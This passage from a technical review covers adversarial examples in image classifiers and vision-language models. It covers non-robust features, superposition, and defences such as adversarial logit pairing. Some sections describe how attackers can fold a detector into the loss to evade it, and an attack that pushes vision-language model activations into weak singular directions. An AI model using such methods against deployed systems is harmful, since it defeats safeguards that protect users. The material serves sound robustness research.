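Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar measurements. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared attacked ImageNet pictures with real ones. Many of the attacked pictures had features far from those of their original class, and the great majority were closer to the target class. The paper calls these features "inconsistent with those of real images". They are inconsistent with what the picture shows, but we would expect them to be close to the target class if the attack had produced a normal pattern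 for that class. An average distance can't show whether each picture falls within the target class's normal range.

Features also move to another class's region in data poisoning, a different attack that tampers with the training pictures. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the attacker adds a small trigger to some training pictures and labels them as class 0. After training, adding the trigger to a picture of any class moves its features into a compact region near those of class 0. In this attack, the network has learned from its training data to treat the trigger as a sign of class 0.

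### Can a detector find abnormal activity?

If attacked pictures always produced unusual activity, a program could use the activations to reject them without knowing their true class. For example, it could measure the distance $s(x')$ between a picture's features and those of the three nearest training pictures of the predicted class, and reject the picture if $s(x')$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The comparison above suggests that this detector might catch some pictures from the smallest-change attack, but would probably accept pictures that copy a guide's features, because their neighbours are nearly the same as the guide's.

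An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the loss. To make the network answer $t$, the attacker could minimise

$$L(x', t) + c \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - \tau\big),$$

where $c$ sets how much the detector counts. The second term is zero once the picture passes the test, so the search is free to concentrate on the label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. All ten failed, in both white-box and black-box attacks, when Carlini and Wagner designed a loss for each. They conclude that adversarial examples don't intrinsically have the properties researchers had believed they did.

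The result shows that an attack can cause an error without producing the abnormalities these ten early detectors looked for. A defence that checks only whether a pattern looks normal for the predicted class has the same weakness, because the attacker can try to make the pattern look normal. The result doesn't rule out every possible detector, and ordinary attacks may still leave unusual traces, since an attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to avoid them.

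### Perturbations that carry class information

An ordinary cat pattern in a dog picture might still come from a malfunction, if the channels respond to something unrelated to cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the channels often respond to something real. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

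$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here, a non-robust feature is one that helps predict an image's class but doesn't do so reliably under adversarial perturbation. Normal training doesn't distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, because both lower the loss.

A small example, which leaves out the scaling to simplify the arithmetic, shows how a network can come to depend on non-robust features. Suppose a fine texture measures +0.02 in dogs and −0.02 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005, while a shape score measures +0.5 in dogs and −0.5 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two are independent and Gaussian, the best classifier weights each in proportion to its mean divided by its variance, which gives 800 for texture and 8 for shape. A typical dog scores 800 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.5 = 20.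 If an attacker can shift the texture by 8/255, or about 0.031, the texture measurement falls to −0.011 and the total to about −5, which means "cat". The shape score still indicates a dog, but its weight is too small to offset the change in texture.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version of this Gaussian model. The classifier gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little, and they find that it is vulnerable where an attacker can easily move inputs along those directions. Adversarial training in this model acts as if those directions had more variance, which lowers their weight.

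### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test the idea on real networks, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained a normal network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other a fixed rule assigned it, so that all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong class.
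3. They changed the picture slightly until the network gave it the target class. For CIFAR-10, the changes had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. They replaced the true label with the target class and trained a new network from scratch on the result.

Finally, they tested the new network on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
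| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network was trained with the label "cat" only on pictures that looked like something else, so whatever it learned about real cats must have come from the small changes to those pictures.

The version with the fixed rule is the stricter test. In the texture example, an altered dog labelled "cat" has a texture of −0.011 and a shape score near +0.5. A network trained on such pictures will label a real cat correctly if it learns from texture, but will label it "dog" if it learns from shape. Learning from the visible content of the pictures therefore leads to wrong answers on the test, yet the new network still gets 43.7% right.

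In the random version, the visible content does not predict the new label at first, but the attack can make it slightly predictive. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but each attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, which restores a little of the correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that a network can get a small amount of test accuracy from this effect. It may account for part of the 63.3%, but in the fixed-rule version such features still point to the original class.

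Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues closely resembles the copying attack. They changed a random starting picture until its last hidden features matched those of a second picture, then gave the result the second picture's label. When the features came from a normal network, the resulting pictures looked more like the starting picture than the second one. A new network trained on them still classified ordinary test pictures well, but it had almost no robustness. When the features came from an adversarially trained network, normal training on the resulting pictures gave good accuracy and considerable robustness. Another network can therefore learn the classes from copied features, and the source of those features affects whether that network is robust.

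On this account, an attacked dog picture produces a cat's pattern because it now contains a cue that really does accompany cats in photographs, not because any channel has malfunctioned. The account is still influential. For instance, *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes vulnerability to excessive reliance on non-robust features rather than to errors in how the network encodes pictures. People may also be able to sense some of these cues. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a test in which people had to choose the label a computer would give, and they did better than chance on most of the adversarial pictures.

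### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no such cues. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the victim $f$ and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. His attack takes steps that lower

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The victim network should output the target class $t$, while the other ten should still output the true class $y$. The second term discourages changes that contain a general sign of a cat, because the other ten networks would probably respond to such a sign.

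With a budget of 8/255, the attack made the victim choose the target class for 98.6% of pictures, but only 0.8% had the same effect on a newly trained ResNet-18. For targeted PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every picture to the next class in the list. He measured how often the new network gave unaltered test pictures their true class, and how often it gave them the next class, as their appearance in the training set would suggest:

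| Attack used on the training pictures | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the non-transferring changes. Even the PGD results are mixed. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the images' appearance influenced the new network more than the attacker's changes did, though 23.7% accuracy is still remarkable for a network whose training labels were all wrong.

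He also constructed a problem that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart under changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of just 0.01 then altered its answer for almost every test picture. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Here the vulnerability comes from overfitting to wrong labels. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is another possible cause within the network.

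Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept these examples in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also argue that the result supports their view. In their own experiments, the types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original attacks. Nakkiran's changes fit this trend because they don't transfer to other networks and networks don't learn from them.

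*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objects that a network trained on another network's answers might simply be copying that network, a process known as distillation, whatever the changes to the pictures contain. But if enough answers from one network were sufficient, training on Nakkiran's pictures should also have worked, since the victim gave nearly all of them the labels used in training. Engstrom and colleagues hypothesize that the second network learns to rely on the same useful features as the first.

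Both sides now agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Since standard PGD produces changes that transfer to other networks and that networks can learn from, real class information probably plays a large part in the errors that most robustness tests measure. Nakkiran didn't examine internal activations, so his adversarial images might produce an ordinary pattern of the target class in the attacked network. This possibility and the copying attack on untrained networks are reasons not to infer too much from an ordinary-looking pattern, which may reflect a cue that accompanies the class in real photographs or only a peculiarity of one network.

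### Directions that lose information

Evidence from a different kind of network, the vision-language model, points back towards corruption. These models take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 what a picture showed, and attacked the picture to make the description as different as possible from the original.

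The analysis concerns linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix $W$. The singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives perpendicular input directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and the layer scales the part of the input along each direction by the corresponding singular value. Suppose a layer has two directions, with singular values of 10 and 0.001. An input of size 5 along the first direction produces an output of size 50, but an input of the same size along the second produces an output of size 0.005. An attack that turns the input from the strong direction towards the weak one therefore removes most of what later layers could have used.

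For $N$ token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$, they measure how much of the input lies along a chosen set of $k$ directions:

$$\Psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{v_j^\top h_i}{\|h_i\|_2}\right)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the chosen directions. In the example with two directions, an input of (3, 4) has 64% of its squared length along the weak one.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first used an existing attack that makes internal activations as different as possible from those of the clean picture, without using singular values. Across 100 pictures, the inputs to certain fully connected layers moved towards the ten weakest directions, while their share along the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. The inputs to attention layers, which pass information between tokens, didn't show this trend.

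They then built an attack that pushes activations towards the weakest directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, the best setting used only this goal, and it damaged the descriptions more than six other attacks did. Pushing towards the strongest directions instead caused only minor damage. This comparison is better evidence than the first measurement because it comes from intervening on the direction of the activations. But on Gemma 3, the new attack was at most 3% better than the best of the others.

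Several details weaken the case for a general explanation. The researchers chose which layers to attack by trial and error on a small validation set, and their step-by-step measurements on Gemma 3 cover only two images. Their counts also don't support their suggestion that Qwen2.5-VL suffered most because it has the largest proportion of near-zero singular values. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's linear layers outside attention, compared with 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's. The counts include any layer with at least one very weak direction, so they give little information about how many such directions each layer has.

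The result is also hard to compare with those on classifiers. The models answer in free text, so there are no class patterns for the activations to match. The attack in the first measurement pushes activations away from their clean values and has no wrong class as a target. If clean activations lie mostly along strong directions, almost any large change might increase the share along weak ones, so a comparison with random changes of the same size would be useful.

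Still, the study identifies a way for an attack to succeed without imitating another class, by moving information to where the next layer nearly erases it. Under the new attack, Qwen2.5-VL produced meaningless text for a coastal scene, but LLaVA-1.5 described an ambulance as an unrelated car crash. An attack that removes information can therefore produce a coherent description of something else, so a sensible wrong answer does not prove that the activity behind it was ordinary.

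## Can features that share dimensions explain why small changes disturb the pattern?

Ilyas and colleagues traced many adversarial examples to cues in photographs that small changes can reverse. Their account concerns the data and doesn't explain how a network's layers represent those cues, or why a slight change to the pixels can shift so many channels at once. Superposition is one possible explanation. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs the readings of others.

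### Features as directions

A layer's 64 channel averages define a point in a space with 64 dimensions. On this view, the point is a sum of directions,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is how strongly the picture shows that feature. A feature here is a single property of the picture, such as a pointed ear or a wheel, not the layer's whole latent feature. A feature need not have a channel of its own, because its direction can run across many channels.

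Later layers can read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It disappears if the directions are perpendicular, but a space of 64 dimensions has at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions. If the layer represents 200 features, some of their directions must overlap.

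Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a second condition. Features count as superposed only if some decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. They also warn that a channel responding to several things doesn't prove superposition. Two perpendicular features can both run across the same two channels, so each channel responds to both features, but neither feature interferes with reading the other.

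### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −0.5, so activating one feature by 1 changes the reading of each other feature by −0.5. If the network then sets negative values to zero, it gets these results:

| Features in the picture | Readings | After negative values become zero |
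|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, but it recovers two active features at half strength each and can't distinguish all three from none. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one picture.

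An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary pictures rarely contain. Raising the first feature by 0.1 and lowering each of the other two by 0.1 moves the first feature's reading by 0.2, twice as far as if the directions were perpendicular.

With more features, tiny overlaps add up. Suppose 200 features each have an inner product of 0.05 with the direction for "cat ear", and the network subtracts 0.3 from its reading along that direction to suppress interference. An ordinary picture that activates three of the 200 at strength 1 produces interference of 0.15, which the subtraction removes. An attack that raises all 200 by 0.05 produces $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. After the subtraction, 0.2 remains, so the network detects a faint cat ear in a picture without one. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, except that the many small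 changes now affect features instead of pixels.

### Toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that squeeze a list of feature values $x$ through a narrow layer and try to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so the researchers can measure every overlap between features directly. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them in the same space, and vulnerability to attack more than tripled. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

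The geometry predicts some increase in sensitivity when features share dimensions. If $N$ features are spread as evenly as possible over $D$ dimensions, an attacker who can change the feature values by an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon$ can move a reading by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/D}$. The factor $\sqrt{N/D}$ is 1.22 for three directions in a plane and 2.24 for five features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments using 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, lowering the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with one gradient step whose length was 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. This supports the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, but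 sparsity changes the inputs as well as how much features overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should by themselves make the networks less vulnerable, so the true effect of superposition may be larger.

They then tested whether adversarial training in turn affects superposition, by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they compared closely, the normally trained network had about twice the average interference. Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in this setting. The robust networks were often even more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so Gorton and Lewis suspected that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their amount.

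### An indirect measurement in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each of a layer's activation vectors from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained them on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. When allowed the same number of directions per activation vector, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

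Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But a robust network might discard fine detail and so have simpler activations, which any method would reconstruct more easily. Even if they are right, the experiment shows only that adversarial training affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet-18 and see whether robustness changed too.

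They also counted how many dictionary directions each image activated. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. The PGD figure fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features, and it resembles Bai and colleagues' finding that attacks activate rarely used channels. The FGSM figure is harder to reconcile with the idea of overlapping features, because FGSM also fools most undefended networks. A comparison with random noise would help too.

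### A task with a known right answer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classification instead of reconstruction. (The first version appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.) In its synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

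The network multiplies the input by an encoder $W_e$, which compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then takes the inner product with a direction $w_c$ for each class $c$. To raise the logit of a target class $t$ over that of the source class $s$ as much as possible under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker should use

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to how far its direction points from the source towards the target.

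For example, take four classes in a plane, with A pointing right, B up, C left and D down. Evidence for C then counts against A, and evidence for D counts against B. To turn A into B, the formula lowers A and D and raises B and C, all by the same amount:

| Input | Evidence for A, B, C, D | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.5, −0.8, −0.5) |
| Attacked | (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.7, −0.6, −0.7) |

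A still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs B. With four perpendicular directions, the logits would equal the evidence and the output would still be A.

Overlap alone doesn't explain why small changes disturb the pattern. If the three directions at 120 degrees stood for three classes, the difference between any two logits would be exactly 1.5 times the difference in evidence, so the network would always choose the class with the most evidence. Equal overlaps shift all logits by the same amount, so only unequal overlaps create errors. The ten classes of a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network have equal overlaps in the last hidden layer, so interference between classes in that layer is an unlikely source of the network's errors.

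PGD found perturbations close to those the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. The agreement with PGD is not very surprising, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits. It would also occur in a linear network without superposition. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, still reached a similarity of 0.55 in the largest setting.

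The control experiments are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell as Stevinson and colleagues packed more classes into each dimension:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
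| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes could make the task harder regardless of overlap, but in the table, the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 11.1% for the network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions.

### Why attacks transfer

The optimal perturbation depends only on inner products, which stay the same when all the directions rotate together. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same optimal perturbation.

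Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were independent, networks from different random starts learned different arrangements of them, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the classes were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a circle, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. They suggest that training places features that often occur together where they interfere least, so the arrangement depends on the data.

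Features that share dimensions could also explain why Nakkiran's attacks fool only one network. Such an attack might exploit overlaps specific to that network, while ordinary PGD mostly exploits overlaps that any network learns from the same photographs. Nobody has checked this on his images.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow linear layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they compared two profiles. The first lists how much the change in the image pushes towards each class, according to the gradients. The second lists how much each class direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, the target class's direction minus the source's, and it depends only on the last layer's weights. They left out the source and target classes, whose values would agree automatically. In one example, an attack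 that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, the results were:

| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of the profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
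| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, as it did in a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention). But geometry alone produces part of this trend. With a single dimension, the activation could only move up or down, so to a first approximation any attack that raised the target over the source would give a perfect correlation. With two dimensions, the activation still has little freedom to move differently.

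The last column is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. Between the narrowest and the widest layer, the average overlap falls to a fifth, yet accuracy under attack rises by only about two points, so removing most of the interference between class directions leaves the network almost as vulnerable as before. Earlier layers may still contain superposed features, which these experiments don't measure. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue against a different explanation, that narrow layers simply make a network worse at everything. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy, from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed.

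Stevinson and colleagues found similar profiles without a narrow layer when they used strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. As the effective number of dimensions in the activations fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability, but the correlation measures the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. They conclude, with appropriate caution, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

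### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks but did not explain why. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the network stops representing non-robust features, so fewer features share the same space.

He used the same design of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but decided in advance which features would be robust. He multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, so that an attack could easily overwhelm the 70 weak ones. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01 after training. At all four sparsity levels he tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90), the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the normally trained network dropped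 none.

Photographs contain many weak cues that help to predict the label, and in normal training a network can lower its loss by representing them, even if they must overlap. Adversarial training makes these cues useless, so the network drops them, which leaves more room for the remaining features. In Elimadi's networks, the number of features per dimension falls from 5 to 1.5.

The match is exact largely because of how Elimadi built the data. He set the attacker's budget at 10% of the average input length, which depends mostly on the strong features. His data-generating code implies a budget of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value, so it is unsurprising that all 70 were dropped. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used it for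 features that are predictive but easy to reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation.

The accounts also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on how far an attacker can move the feature relative to how well it predicts the label. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on how the network represents the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it perpendicular to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one that doesn't.

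### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They too trained sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activity spreads over the dictionary. If $p_i$ is the share of all activity that belongs to direction $i$, the effective number of features is

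$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active directions count as 4 features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.

In small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, adversarial training as much as doubled this number when there were two classes and lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell in early layers and rose sharply in deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size.

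The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may come partly from measurement, since a low reconstruction error is not the same as an even spread of activity. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is also a hard task for a ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues would also expect superposition to fall on such tasks. But if their count measures superposition correctly, their results rule out the claim that a network must reduce superposition to become robust.

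Shi and colleagues conclude from this literature that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks. They note that one can't tell from the attack formula alone whether superposition causes the weakness, and that the tests on deep networks correlate attacks with the last layer's weights instead of recovering features from intermediate layers. Elhage and colleagues were already "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

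### What a fixed pattern would leave unchanged

If superposition is present, it helps explain how small changes disturb the pattern, a step missing from the hypothesis of Hu and colleagues. An attack can change hundreds of features slightly, and because the features overlap, these changes can add up to a noticeable shift in the relative sizes of the channel averages. The shift may involve classes unrelated to the original label or the new one, like the ship and the horse in the attack on the truck.

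But pulling the patterns of clean images towards a class pattern need not remove the overlaps. In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the target class draw level with the source is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{z_s - z_t}{\|W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the source class on the clean input, and the denominator is how strongly that lead responds to small changes. In the example with four classes, the lead is 0.3 and the denominator is 2, so a change of length 0.15 is enough to remove the lead. A constraint on clean patterns might increase the lead, for example by moving the patterns of unusual pictures of a class closer to those of typical ones. But if training increased the lead by doubling every weight in the encoder, the denominator would also double, so the network would be no more robust, and the z-scored pattern would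 stay the same.

The other two parts of the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint may change the denominator more. Training with random noise penalises a network for reacting strongly to small changes. Random channel selection resembles dropout, which switches off random units during training. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the effective number of features by up to half in small networks, with some loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether those networks were harder to attack.

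## Does matching attacked features to clean ones improve adversarial training?

A constraint on the feature patterns of clean images affects attacked images only indirectly. Adversarial training already produces an attacked copy of every training image, so researchers can penalise the difference between the network's features for the image and for its copy. Su and colleagues found that adversarial training alone gives the clean and attacked training images of a class the same average feature. An extra penalty can therefore only reduce the remaining differences, such as those between an individual image and its attacked copy.

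### Pairing the logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied this idea to the logits. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a picture $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$ have the same label, but not that $x'$ is more similar to $x$ than to other pictures of the class. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty for this, averaged over the $m$ pictures in a batch:

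$$J(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|z(x_i) - z(x'_i)\|_2^2.$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, $z$ denotes the logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a clean dog picture has logits of 3 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and the attack swaps them. The squared difference between the clean and attacked logits is 2. If the network halves all its logits, the difference falls to 0.5, but the network still labels the attacked picture "cat". A network can therefore reduce the penalty without becoming more robust, although the cross-entropy loss discourages this because smaller logits mean less confident answers. Shrinking the logits would not reduce a penalty on z-scored patterns.

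Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet and tested them with attacks that aimed for chosen wrong classes, changing each pixel by at most 16/255 over at most 10 steps. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks was 3.9% with adversarial training on mixed batches and 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing (ALP). The gain was much smaller on SVHN, from 44.4% to 46.9% with a limit of 12/255.

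### Longer attacks on ALP

The ImageNet result did not hold up for the model that Kannan and colleagues released. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) found that the model's accuracy dropped considerably when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of the default 20. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen wrong class. The loss around the images was often bumpier than in a normally trained network, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

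Engstrom and colleagues also noted that ALP differs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It includes the loss on clean images, and its ImageNet training uses attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. A network that resists attacks aimed at one class may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at another.

This does not settle whether ALP helps at all. Kannan and colleagues replied privately that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that the released model had learned to classify only clean pictures, whereas the original paper mainly recommends combining pairing with adversarial training. They therefore trained their own small residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack used 400 steps and 100 random starts per image, with a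 budget of 16/255, twice the usual one:

| Pictures in the classification loss | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half clean, half attacked, with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| All attacked | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All attacked, with ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

They tested 1,000 images, so each figure in the last column has a standard error of just under one point. ALP helped when half the pictures in the loss were clean but not when all were attacked. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points in mixed training. When all the training pictures were attacked, it raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. Pairing may therefore mostly compensate for the weaker adversarial training in mixed batches. Mosbach and colleagues were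 not sure that even the remaining gains were real, because ALP also distorts the loss surface that the attack follows.

### Matching the relations within a batch

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, compare how pictures relate to one another before and after an attack. Their method, LFRC, takes the channel averages $x_i$ of each picture in a batch of $B$, scales them to length 1, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

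$$q_i = \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|_2}, \qquad M_{ij} = q_i^\top q_j.$$

The result is a table with $B$ rows and $B$ columns. When Liu and colleagues sorted the pictures by class, the clean tables had bright blocks along the diagonal, because pictures of the same class had similar features. The blocks were fainter in the attacked tables, even for adversarially trained networks. The six animal classes of CIFAR-10 also formed one large block, so the networks partly confused these classes before any attack.

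They then measured, for each batch, how much an attack changed the table of similarities and how many more pictures the network got wrong. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for plain adversarial training, 0.43 for ALP and 0.37 for TRADES, so the change in similarities accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in added errors between batches.

With $M'$ for the attacked pictures' table, the loss is

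$$L_{\text{LFRC}} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{|M'_{ij} - M_{ij}|},$$

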